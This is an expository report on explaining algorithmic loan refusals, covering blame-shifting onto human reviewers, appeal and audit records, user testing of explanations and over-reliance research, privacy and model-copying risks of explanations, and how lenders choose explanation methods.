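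Working conditions also matter. An officer with only seconds per case can't use the explanation, and seeing the model's score before forming her own view may bias her judgement. Sterz and colleagues add that requiring a report after each override may discourage justified overrides. A lender could reduce this problem by also requiring reasons for a sample of the cases where officers agreed with the model.

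*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how a loss of choice affects people's sense of responsibility. Its 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions, but for some participants an AI system had disabled all except four, two or one. Participants left with one action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, and felt they knew less and had less influence on what happened. They did not hold the developer more responsible.

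Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The study measured only how people felt, which limits the reassurance it could offer designers who want to remove dangerous choices. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer might add a useless second option to make someone feel responsible. A loan officer's willingness to accept blame is therefore poor evidence that she deserves it.

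### How an explanation can shift the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest operator, even if she had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the operator protects the system by absorbing the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought too much was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters. But early newspaper reports attributed the accident to human error, and that explanation persisted even after later reports described the wider failures.

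Explanations could make this worse in lending. If a loan officer signs beneath a chart of reasons for the model's refusal, the lender can later say that she knew why the model refused the applicant and that she agreed. Her signature would look like proof of responsibility even if she had no time to read the chart and no power to act on it.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, describe how explanations could shift blame from developers to the system or the decision subject. A system that gives reasons may look like an agent that acted on them, and a decision subject who receives advice may seem to have controlled the result. Developers could exploit both impressions. The evidence is indirect, since much of it concerns how people blame machines in general, but the risk is plausible enough for a lender to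 guard against.

Before naming an officer as responsible, the lender should check how much power she actually had to change decisions. If officers overrode 40 refusals last year and managers reinstated 38 of those refusals, responsibility lies mainly with the managers and whoever set the policy. Sterz and colleagues allow that more than one person can be responsible, so finding an officer at fault doesn't clear the lender.

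### Better explanations or better systems

Edwards and Veale argue for moving from a right to an explanation towards a "right to better decisions". They wrote before the European court confirmed the right to an explanation in 2025, but their main objections still apply. Using such a right takes time and persistence, and they report that mainly journalists and insiders made effective use of the older European right to see one's own data. An explanation also often arrives after the harm, and bias may be visible only when the decisions about everyone are compared. They call the resulting illusion of a remedy the "transparency fallacy".

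Suppose false records cause 100 of the lender's refusals in a year. If ten of the refused applicants appeal and all ten win, 90 wrongful refusals still stand. Better explanations might lead more people to appeal, but checking the records before deciding would help all 100.

Edwards and Veale recommend assessing a system's impact before using it, certifying systems, and letting civil society groups bring complaints without a victim's request. But the law does not require organisations to publish their data protection impact assessments, and certifiers depend on fees from the companies they are supposed to discipline. Edwards and Veale would keep individual rights as one tool among several.

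Pamuk thinks the usual explanations focus on the wrong things. She separates five things a government could justify: the decision about one person, the rule behind it, the system's target, how its makers trained it for that target and how well they did so, and the system's effects on society. Counterfactuals and disclosures about the model address the first two. A system-level justification covers the other three, which the officials who run the system must give in public.

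Her main success story comes from 2020, when the pandemic cancelled exams and the British government used an algorithm to assign A-level grades, which decide university places. The algorithm combined each school's past results with its students' rankings. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. One of them might have received a counterfactual explanation saying they needed a higher rank, which would have added to the burden on the people the system had treated worst. Because the government explained its aims, which included limiting grade inflation, the public could connect those choices to the results. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

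As Pamuk notes, this algorithm did not use machine learning, so its makers could explain each design choice more easily than most. The students also belonged to a single year group and could compare their results. Refused borrowers seldom know one another, and a private lender doesn't answer to voters. A regulator could still make the lender publish its target, how many good borrowers it will refuse to avoid one default, and which groups bear those mistakes. Pamuk accepts that a system-level justification achieves little without an engaged public and effective sanctions.

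Correcting an error in one person's case also requires an explanation of that case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* observes that the information needed to justify a model for a population may differ greatly from what one person needs to understand the decision about her. A student whose school had entered the wrong ranking would have needed someone to find that entry, however well the government had defended the algorithm.

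Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, propose that individual decisions be justified. They argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves people better than seeing how the algorithm works, including when they want to contest the decision.

### The appeal file and the audit file

The lender should create the appeal file when it refuses the applicant, so that it can't adjust its reasons after she complains. She should receive a copy without having to ask.

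| Part of the appeal file | Contents for this refusal |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused with 50 points when she needed 60, the date, and the version of the formula |
| Facts and sources | Income of 30, debt of 5 and one missed payment, with the source of each; for the missed payment, also the account and month |
| Reasons | Her debt and her missed payment each cost ten points, and she would have passed without either one |
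| Justification | Why the lender counts these facts, and its evidence for the weights |
| Human involvement | Whether a loan officer reviewed the case, what the officer saw and what the officer could change |
| New evidence | How to submit a bank statement, a hospital letter or anything else the formula ignored |
| Review | A named reviewer who did not make the first decision, the reviewer's power to reverse it, the grounds for reversal and the deadline |
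| Outcome | An answer to each of her points and, if she wins, a new decision and a correction sent to the credit bureau |

The audit file covers everyone, including people who were approved and people who never appealed.

| Part of the audit file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Commissioning | Who approved the system, for what purpose, and which alternatives they rejected |
| Data | Where the past records came from, and which people are missing from them |
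| Model | Every version with its dates, weights, threshold and test results, and any equally accurate rivals |
| Decisions | The inputs, score, result and letter for each application, with any override and whether it stood |
| Explanations | The method, settings and reference group, the results of the honesty and fairness checks, and the record of why the lender chose the method |
| Effects | Approval rates, known errors and distance from approval for each group |
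| Appeals | Their number, grounds, results and duration, and the corrections that followed |
| Responsibility | Who made each important choice, and the power, information and time they had |
| Access | A secure copy of the system on which the auditor can run her own cases |

The auditor should choose which cases to inspect, since the lender has an interest in showing her the ones it handled well. She should also use successful appeals to find people who were affected by the same errors but never complained. If 12 of 15 successful appeals involve false reports from the same credit bureau, the lender should recheck every refusal that relied on that bureau and reopen the wrong ones without waiting for an appeal.

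## Testing explanations on the people who use them

The applicant benefits from her appeal file only if she can use it. The lender can check on its own that its letter is true and that following the advice would lead to approval. But it has to test the letter on readers to learn whether she would notice a missed payment listed in error or misread the conditions for reapplying.

Developers of explanation methods rarely test them on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database, of which only 128, or 0.7%, tested a method on people. The true share is probably higher, because the search recognised such tests only by certain phrases in a paper's title or abstract. An earlier survey it cites, of 300 papers from leading conferences, put the share at one in five. Some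 of the 128 tests were also weak, because they asked people whether a method was explainable, yes or no, or compared it with a clearly worse alternative.

### Three levels of testing

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by how close they come to real use. In the most demanding kind, experts use the explanation in their real work, such as diagnosing patients. A less demanding kind gives lay people a simplified task that keeps the essentials. The least demanding kind uses no people and measures a stand-in, such as how few inputs an explanation contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this last kind works best for types of model that have already been validated in tests with people. Without those tests, nobody knows whether the stand-in is related to what people can do with the explanation.

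The lender needs all three kinds of test. It can rerun its formula to check the letter without involving anyone. It can ask volunteers to imagine they have been refused and answer questions about the letter. The volunteers have nothing at stake, but the lender knows which refusals are mistaken because it invented their files. It can also test the letter on real applicants, who do have something at stake, but it seldom knows which of them were wrongly refused.

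### What to measure

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest two tests of understanding. In forward simulation, people use an explanation to predict the model's output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the output to be different. A reader who understands the credit formula can work out that someone with an income of 45, a debt of 5 and one missed payment would be approved, and can name a change that would have got the rejected applicant approved.

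A test of whether people detect an AI system's errors must include cases in which the system is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the system's advice was correct, a limitation it acknowledges. In such a study, someone who always agrees with the system gets a perfect score. The test also needs cases in which the system is right, to identify people who always disagree with it.

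The lender should measure loan officers' appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept. For applicants, the closest equivalent is the share of those with a mistake in their files who get it corrected on appeal. The number of appeals is a poor measure because a confusing letter could produce many hopeless ones.

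Asking people whether they liked an explanation or trust the system is easy, but their answers can be misleading. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from a language model. They rated the model's justification at 5.52 on a seven-point scale when its answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Among people who received a wrong answer, 65% said they were likely to ask a follow-up question when it came without an explanation, compared with 28% when it came with one. A lender could therefore see satisfaction rise because its letter discouraged people from asking questions they needed to ask.

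Trust is a useful measure only alongside the quality of the advice, because a good explanation should lower trust when the advice is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, notes that explanations of incorrect advice sometimes lowered clinicians' trust.

### Whether people catch more mistakes

Even an interpretable model can make its users less alert. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two inputs or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

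People who saw the weights of a two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people using an eight-input model with hidden weights, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

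The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd apartment. When they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference essentially disappeared. People who could see the weights also did better in an experiment where everyone made an estimate before seeing the model. A lender that shows its officers the credit formula could take both precautions by having them read the file first and by flagging anything unusual in it.

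Explanations of an opaque model's answers can simply persuade people to agree with them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words behind the recommendation reached 88%, not a significant difference. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it helped even when the model was wrong, perhaps because people found those mistakes easy to see.

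Bansal and colleagues also explain why many earlier studies had looked more encouraging. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the model did so 87% of the time, and people with the model's help reached 75%. When a model is that much better than its users, an explanation that only makes them follow its advice more often will raise their accuracy.

Medical training doesn't remove the problem. In a randomised study, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states read descriptions of patients admitted with breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged the cause. They were right 73.0% of the time on their own. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations may have helped slightly against the biased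 model, but the difference could be due to chance. The biased model's explanations openly highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Reviews that combine many studies find small average benefits. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) covers 106 experiments and finds that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which keeps adding new studies, also finds that AI helps people but the pair does not beat the better of the two. It finds larger gains in studies where the AI gave explanations, but those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways.

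*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) estimates that explanations add little to what people gain from the AI's advice alone. It also finds larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias. Of the 13 studies of performance in the medical review, five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found that they did harm.

### When checking is easy

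Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the results are mixed because people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they gain from being right. On their account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line drawn through the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

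The line made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which were hard to solve unaided. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than giving no explanation, because following them took so much effort. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version.

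Credit explanations seldom contain anything as easy to check as whether a line crosses a wall in a maze. A loan officer who sees on a chart that debt took ten points off an applicant's score still can't tell whether she would have repaid. The applicant, however, can easily check facts about herself, such as a missed payment, against her own records.

Experts may benefit for a similar reason. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes a manufacturing task in which domain experts received maps of the parts of an image that had influenced the AI. Their median error rate was one-fifth that of people who received only the AI's output. Someone who knows the product can judge the highlighted area herself.

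Practice may matter too. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) attributes the discouraging averages to too little attention to human learning. Some of Bansal's participants, who were told after each answer whether they were right, learned when to ignore the model. A loan officer gets little of this feedback, because she never finds out whether the people she refused would have repaid. A general explanation of how the system works may still help her. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, such explanations made experts better at judging their own ability, and so at deciding which tasks to leave to the AI.

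### Explanations written by language models

Language models write readable explanations that are not always easy to check. In Kim's experiment, the explanations gave reasons for believing an answer and were not presented as descriptions of how the model had reached it.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
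| Answer and links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so people given only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than correct ones. Links reduced over-reliance even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. The links were real and mostly relevant, and fake or irrelevant ones might have done harm. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%).

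People notice a missing step in an AI's reasoning less often than a contradiction or an invented detail. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgement by an AI with its written reasoning. People reported an error in 69% of the arguments that contained a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound arguments, so the 39% includes some correct guesses. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors, but didn't change how much they agreed with the judgement or trusted the system. Trust and agreement were strongly correlated (0.82).

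A lender's refusal letter can mislead by leaving out a second ground for refusal, as some letters in Arunkumar's study did. An applicant can check the facts in the letter against her own papers, but she has no record that would reveal a missing reason, so the lender has to check for omissions itself.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a study of 101 radiologists, who were given 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

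Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's errors. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not, so doctors who saw the reasoning had better advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, doctors followed 30.4% of the diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of those in the standard format. With a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they followed the top one 80% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning still showed a benefit in an analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice, but no significant benefit in one limited to cases where every format was equally right or wrong.

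### More right decisions, fewer errors caught

An explanation can improve decisions overall while making people worse at catching errors. Suppose a loan officer decides 1,000 applications with a system that is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, she accepts 75% of its right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 85% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. She can only approve or refuse, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right decision. Her accuracy is

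p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is how often the system is right, a is the share of right recommendations she accepts, and b is the share of wrong ones she accepts. This gives

without explanations: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 72%

with explanations: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 76%

| Out of 1,000 applications | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she overrides | 200 | 120 |
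| Wrong recommendations she accepts | 80 | 120 |
| All mistakes | 280 | 240 |
| Share of the system's errors she catches | 60% | 40% |

Her accuracy rises because right recommendations are four times as common as wrong ones. Her acceptance of wrong advice could rise by almost four times as many percentage points as her acceptance of right advice, and her overall accuracy would still improve. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the multiple could be almost nineteen. The more accurate the system, the less her overall accuracy shows whether she can still catch its errors.

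The explanations prevent 40 mistakes, which is a serious reason to use them, because a mistaken override can harm an applicant as much as a mistaken recommendation. But if the only goal were to minimize mistakes, the lender would remove the officer, since the system alone would make only 200. A lender that keeps her presumably does so partly to protect applicants the system misjudges, and she protects fewer of them when she has explanations.

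The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose the 80 overrides she no longer makes would have been loans to people who could not repay, and the 40 extra errors she accepts are refusals of people who could. The lender then gets much of the benefit, and the harm falls on the 40 applicants. Her decisions can also become less accurate for a group that the system serves badly, even if they improve on average. If the system is right about only 60% of one group, and she accepts its advice at the same rates as before, her accuracy for that group falls from 69% to 67%.

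If a lender tells applicants that a person reviews every refusal, it should therefore treat it as a failure when the reviewer catches a smaller share of wrongful refusals, even if her overall accuracy rises. It can't use that share alone, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that a language model's output can be partly correct, which makes caught errors harder to count. For example, a refusal may be right while one of its stated reasons is false, so the lender should score the decision and the reasons separately.

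### A test plan for the credit letter

The lender could test its letter in four stages, moving to the next stage only when the letter passes. The numbers of people are rough guides, and the pass marks are for illustration.

| Stage | Who takes part | What they do | The letter or screen fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | 15 people similar to refused applicants, including some who find reading hard | Read the letter aloud and say what they would do next | Two of them misread the same sentence |
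| Controlled trial | 800 volunteers, half with the new letter and half with the present one | Deal with two invented refusals each, one of which contains a false record | Fewer than 80% understand the new letter, or it doesn't help people find more false records |
| Test of reviewers | 50 loan officers | Decide 40 invented appeals each, half of them with the model's reasons on screen | Officers uphold more wrongful refusals when they see the reasons |
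| Live trial | 8,000 refused applicants, assigned at random to one of two letters | Appeal, reapply or do nothing | The new letter doesn't lead to more corrections of false records |

In the controlled trial, each volunteer gets a folder of papers describing the person they are playing. In one of their two cases, the letter reports a missed payment but the bank statement shows that the person paid on time. They then answer these questions:

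- What counted against you?
- Name one change that would have been enough for approval.
- If your income rises to 40 and your debt to 8, does the lender promise to approve you? (It doesn't, because the promise at that income covers a debt of no more than 5.)
- Is anything in the letter wrong, and what would you do about it?

With 400 people for each letter, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who find the false record. The lender should also count how many people dispute the correct record, in case the new letter only makes them more suspicious. Asking whether they liked the letter may reveal rude or frightening wording, but a high rating should not make up for a wrong answer.

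In the test of reviewers, a quarter of the refusals are wrong, so the officers make 250 decisions on wrongful refusals with the model's reasons and 250 without. That is enough to detect a change as large as the one in the example. If the officers do worse with the reasons, the lender could hide them until the officers have recorded their own views, then repeat the test with new appeals.

Both letters must be truthful and lawful before the live trial starts. If 2% of the 8,000 refusals rest on a false record, each letter will go to 80 of those applicants. That is enough to give a good chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of false records that applicants get corrected. After the deadline for appeals, independent reviewers recheck all 8,000 files to find the mistakes that nobody reported. The lender then corrects those too and reopens the decisions.

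Before each stage, the lender should write down what it will measure and what score counts as a pass, and it should have someone other than the letter's designers run the test. If the letter fails, the lender should test the rewritten version on new people, because the previous readers already know where the false record is.

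## Settling conflicts and recording the choice

A letter can pass tests with readers and still disadvantage someone else. Giving the applicant more detail can reduce past borrowers' privacy or let competitors copy the lender's formula. A better explanation method may reduce these conflicts but won't remove them all, so the lender has to decide who gives up what and be able to defend that decision to those who lose by it.

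### Detail against comprehension

The lender can ease this conflict by providing different amounts of detail in a one-page letter, an online calculator and the full appeal file. The letter matters most because many people go no further. Similarly, most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked a link to check an answer.

The first page should therefore contain the information that the applicant would be worst off without. That includes the deadline for appealing and the facts on file, since she may be the only person who can tell that a fact is false. The lender's evidence for its weights can go on a later page, because she can look it up if she decides to dispute the rule.

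With hundreds of inputs, even the facts won't fit on a page. The lender could list only those where correcting a plausible error would have reversed the decision, perhaps eight out of 300, and attach the rest. This would miss a refusal caused by several small errors together, so its staff should check the full list for any applicant who falls just short of approval.

### The privacy of people in the data

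*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. These attacks can copy the model, reveal whether a person's record was in the training data, or reconstruct a person's private details. The review found no family of explanation methods that is always unsafe. The risk depends on what the explanation reveals, how the attacker gets it and what the attacker already knows.

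Finding out that someone's record was in a lender's training data may reveal that they once borrowed from that lender. This is harmless if the lender is a high-street bank, but not if it specialises in people coming out of bankruptcy. Training tends to push the boundary between approval and refusal away from the training records. An attacker who has a person's details can therefore submit them, see how large a change the counterfactual explanation gives for reversing the decision, and treat a large change as a sign that the person was in the data.

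*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) tested this kind of attack. According to Oksuz and colleagues' review, on home-equity credit data the attack ranked a person from the training data above an outsider 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When set to wrongly flag only 1% of outsiders, it identified 5.13% of the people in the training data. In several tests on income and diabetes data, it did little better than guessing.

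The harm from an attack that identifies 5.13% of past borrowers depends on what share of the attacker's list are past borrowers. With 10,000 past borrowers and 10,000 outsiders, the attack would correctly name 513 borrowers and wrongly name 100 outsiders, so 84% of its accusations would be right. With 10,000 past borrowers among a million people, it would wrongly name 9,900 outsiders, and only 5% of its accusations would be right. The attack is therefore a poor way to search a whole population but a real danger to someone the attacker already suspects.

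Explanations that cite training examples are much riskier for privacy. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) studied a method that explains an output by showing the training records that influenced it most. When the input was itself a training record, the explanation often included that record, and for data with many features an attacker could reconstruct almost the entire dataset. Unusual records tend to have more influence on training, so members of minorities were at particularly high risk.

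Defences exist, but some conflict with honesty. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image models and found that their default settings leaked up to 74.9% more about who was in the training data than earlier work had reported. Trimming extreme values, adding noise and hiding some values cut the leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. A small average loss can still make one person's letter wrong. If the applicant's SHAP contributions are −10 for income and −8 for missed payments, three points of noise on each could turn them into −7 and −11 and give her the wrong main reason.

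It is usually better to protect people while training the model. Differential privacy adds enough randomness to training that the model would come out almost the same with or without any one person's record. An explanation computed only from such a model can't break the formal guarantee, but *Explanations Leak* (2026) found that releasing counterfactuals can substantially weaken the protection in practice. The guarantee is an upper limit on leakage, and an attack can get closer to that limit without passing it. The same paper found that private training doesn't necessarily make explanations worse. However, *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) applied differential privacy to the explanations themselves and found that it added more noise for minority groups, so a lender that uses differential privacy should repeat its fairness checks afterwards.

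This risk is small for the three-input credit formula because three weights fitted to thousands of borrowers reveal little about any one borrower. Shokri and colleagues also found that such attacks failed on artificial data with few inputs.

The applicant's own privacy needs more care. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that recover a person's details from a stolen or shared explanation, even if the model never trained on them. Compared with all applicants, who average an income of 40, a debt of 4 and 0.2 missed payments, her contributions are −10, −2 and −8. Anyone who has those numbers and the weights can work backwards:

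income: 40 − 10 = 30

debt: 4 + 2 ÷ 2 = 5

missed payments: 0.2 + 8 ÷ 10 = 1

Leaving her figures off a chart therefore doesn't hide them. The lender should guard the chart as carefully as it guards her bank statements.

### How three counterfactuals reveal the formula

The lender could tell the applicant that it would have approved her with 10 more income, 5 less debt or one fewer missed payment. If she guesses that the score is a weighted sum and that each change is only just enough, she can compare the weights. Ignoring plus and minus signs,

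10 × income weight = 5 × debt weight = 1 × missed-payment weight

so the weights are in the ratio 1:2:10. She also knows that an income of 40 with her present debt and record only just passes, and 40 − 2 × 5 − 10 × 1 = 20. The lender's rule must therefore be to approve anyone for whom

income − 2 × debt − 10 × missed payments ≥ 20

She still doesn't know that everyone starts with 40 points or that the threshold is 60, but she doesn't need to, because her version gives the same decision as the lender's for every possible applicant.

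The calculation gives an exact answer because each change brings her score exactly to the threshold. If her income had been 32, she would have been only eight points short. Removing the missed payment would then have put her two points above the threshold, and she could have worked out only that it had lowered her score by at least eight points.

More complicated models take more effort to copy, though often not much more. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on a standard income dataset that used counterfactuals from 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with the original model about 93% of the time. Giving people several varied counterfactuals helps them choose, but it also helps an attacker map the model's decision boundary. Limiting how often each person can use the calculator slows copying, but an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts.

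Whether copying a model is harmful depends on who copies it and what they use the copy for. A competitor could use it to avoid the cost of developing its own model. A consumer group could use the same technique to check whether the model disadvantages women. Security researchers might class that as an attack, but accountability requires this kind of scrutiny.

### Gaming, and when the rule should be public

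Lenders often say that applicants would game a published rule, meaning they would raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Moving a debt into a brother's name the day before applying is gaming. Paying off the debt or getting a false record corrected is not, although the correction raises the score just as quickly as moving the debt.

Applicants can game a lending rule only through an input that is easy to change and only loosely connected with repayment. A lender that refuses to disclose its rule should therefore say which input people would fake, and how. In the credit formula, the lender can check income against payslips and debt against credit records, and applicants can't undo a missed payment by learning that it lowers their score by ten points. The lender can also publish how often it refuses people who would have repaid, and how this differs between groups, since nobody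 can use an error rate to get a loan.

Publishing a rule can even help the organisation that uses it. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) built a mathematical model of a firm that wants to hire talented people. The firm looks at one feature that makes workers more productive, such as a skill, and another that only correlates with talent. Anyone who knows about the second feature can fake it with little effort. While the rule is secret, talented applicants can rely partly on the second feature and put less work into the first. Once the firm publishes the rule, everybody fakes the second feature, so talented applicants have to improve their skills to stand out. Under a broad set of conditions, the firm ends up with better workers than it did under the secret rule.

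When the firm gained from publishing its rule, applicants were usually worse off because they had to spend more to get the same job, though under some conditions both gained. This result is about an imaginary labour market, so it isn't evidence about lending. It does show that the usual argument for secrecy is incomplete, because people may respond to a published rule by improving what the lender cares about.

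A lender should publish its rule, even if this puts it at some disadvantage, when people can't easily do without what it offers, need to plan before they apply and can't easily fake the inputs. The credit formula meets all three conditions, but a check for organised fraud usually doesn't. If the lender blocks applications when twenty arrive from one device, announcing this would help fraudsters and hardly anyone else. The lender can publish the formula and show the fraud check only to its regulator.

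### Trade secrets

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that a firm that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the regulator or a court. That body, rather than the firm, weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see. The person should still receive some information. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules this out, because the balance depends on each case and a country can't fix the result in advance.

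This keeps a valuable secret from competitors without letting the lender judge its own claim, but it can be slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the firm owed the customer more information, and the dispute was still unresolved when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. Few refused borrowers would wait that long, so a lender with a secret worth protecting should deposit its model and its reasons for secrecy with the regulator before it refuses anyone.

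If an applicant can work out a lender's formula from a three-sentence explanation, the lender has little reason to go to court to keep it secret. The lender has a better case for keeping the repayment records behind the formula secret, because they cost money to collect and contain other people's data.

### Cost against coverage

A conversation with an adviser can explain more than a letter, but it costs far more. Suppose the lender refuses 100,000 people a year, 2% of them because of a false record, and has 200,000 to spend on explanations. A letter costs 1 per person and gets 30% of the false records corrected, while an adviser costs 25 per person and gets 60% corrected.

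| How the lender spends the money | People who get an explanation | False records corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers only | 8,000 | 96 |
| Letters for everyone, with half the budget left over | 100,000 | 600 |

The cheaper method does better because it reaches everyone, even though it is half as good for each person. It also leaves enough for 4,000 conversations. The lender should keep these for people who ask for one, dispute a record or can't use the letter, and should not offer them first to the customers it most wants to win back.

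The comparison holds only if the letter is true. Sending a false explanation to 100,000 people is worse than sending a true one to 8,000, so the price should include from the start the cost of checking each letter.

### Matching methods to needs

In *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) propose writing a card for each method and one for each audience. The method's card describes what it explains, which models it works with and how it produces its results. The audience's card records what people want to learn and what limits apply, and comes with a questionnaire for gathering this information. Someone then compares the two cards.

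They deliberately leave the audience's needs off the method's card. A method can't simply be marked as meeting the need for "privacy", because privacy may mean hiding the model, certain people's records or certain inputs, and one method can protect one of these while exposing another. For example, a single counterfactual reveals little about the credit formula but something about the applicant's finances.

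Vermeire and colleagues found no general rule for matching methods to needs. One need may depend on several properties of a method, and one property may serve several needs. They therefore recommend analysing each use separately and recording in writing how far the chosen method meets the needs and what risks it brings. They were still testing the proposal through interviews when they published it. Its main value is that it makes the lender ask people what they need before looking at methods, but it doesn't say what to do when needs conflict.

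### What a weighted score decides

One popular way to settle conflicts between criteria is to score each method on every criterion, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), published in *Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction*, offers a tool for this. The tool starts with 113 methods and removes those that don't suit the data or the model. The user then enters test results and weights for the remaining methods, and the tool applies ten ranking formulas and combines their results.

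The tool can also set the weights itself, giving more weight to criteria that separate the methods widely and don't repeat other criteria. In a diabetes example, several criteria got zero weight because every method scored the same on them. This is harmless if the methods all do well on those criteria, but if every method were equally unfaithful, faithfulness would also get zero weight and the tool would still rank one method first.

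In an example based on German credit data, the tool compared four methods on 23 criteria. SHAP came first with the original weights. The researchers then changed the weights and recalculated the ranking 200 times, and LIME came first in 81.5% of the results. They concluded that LIME was the more robust and reliable choice.

The way they changed the weights undermines that conclusion. They added the same amount to every weight, or subtracted it, and then rescaled the weights to add up to one. With 23 criteria, an equal share is 0.0435, and adding 0.4 left every weight between about 0.042 and 0.050. Subtracting 0.4 also pushed the weights close together but reversed their order of importance. Many of the 200 calculations therefore repeated almost the same test. They show that LIME tends to rank first when all 23 criteria count about equally. They don't show which method would rank first if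 someone thought faithfulness three times as important as ease of use, and the 81.5% isn't the probability that LIME is the right choice.

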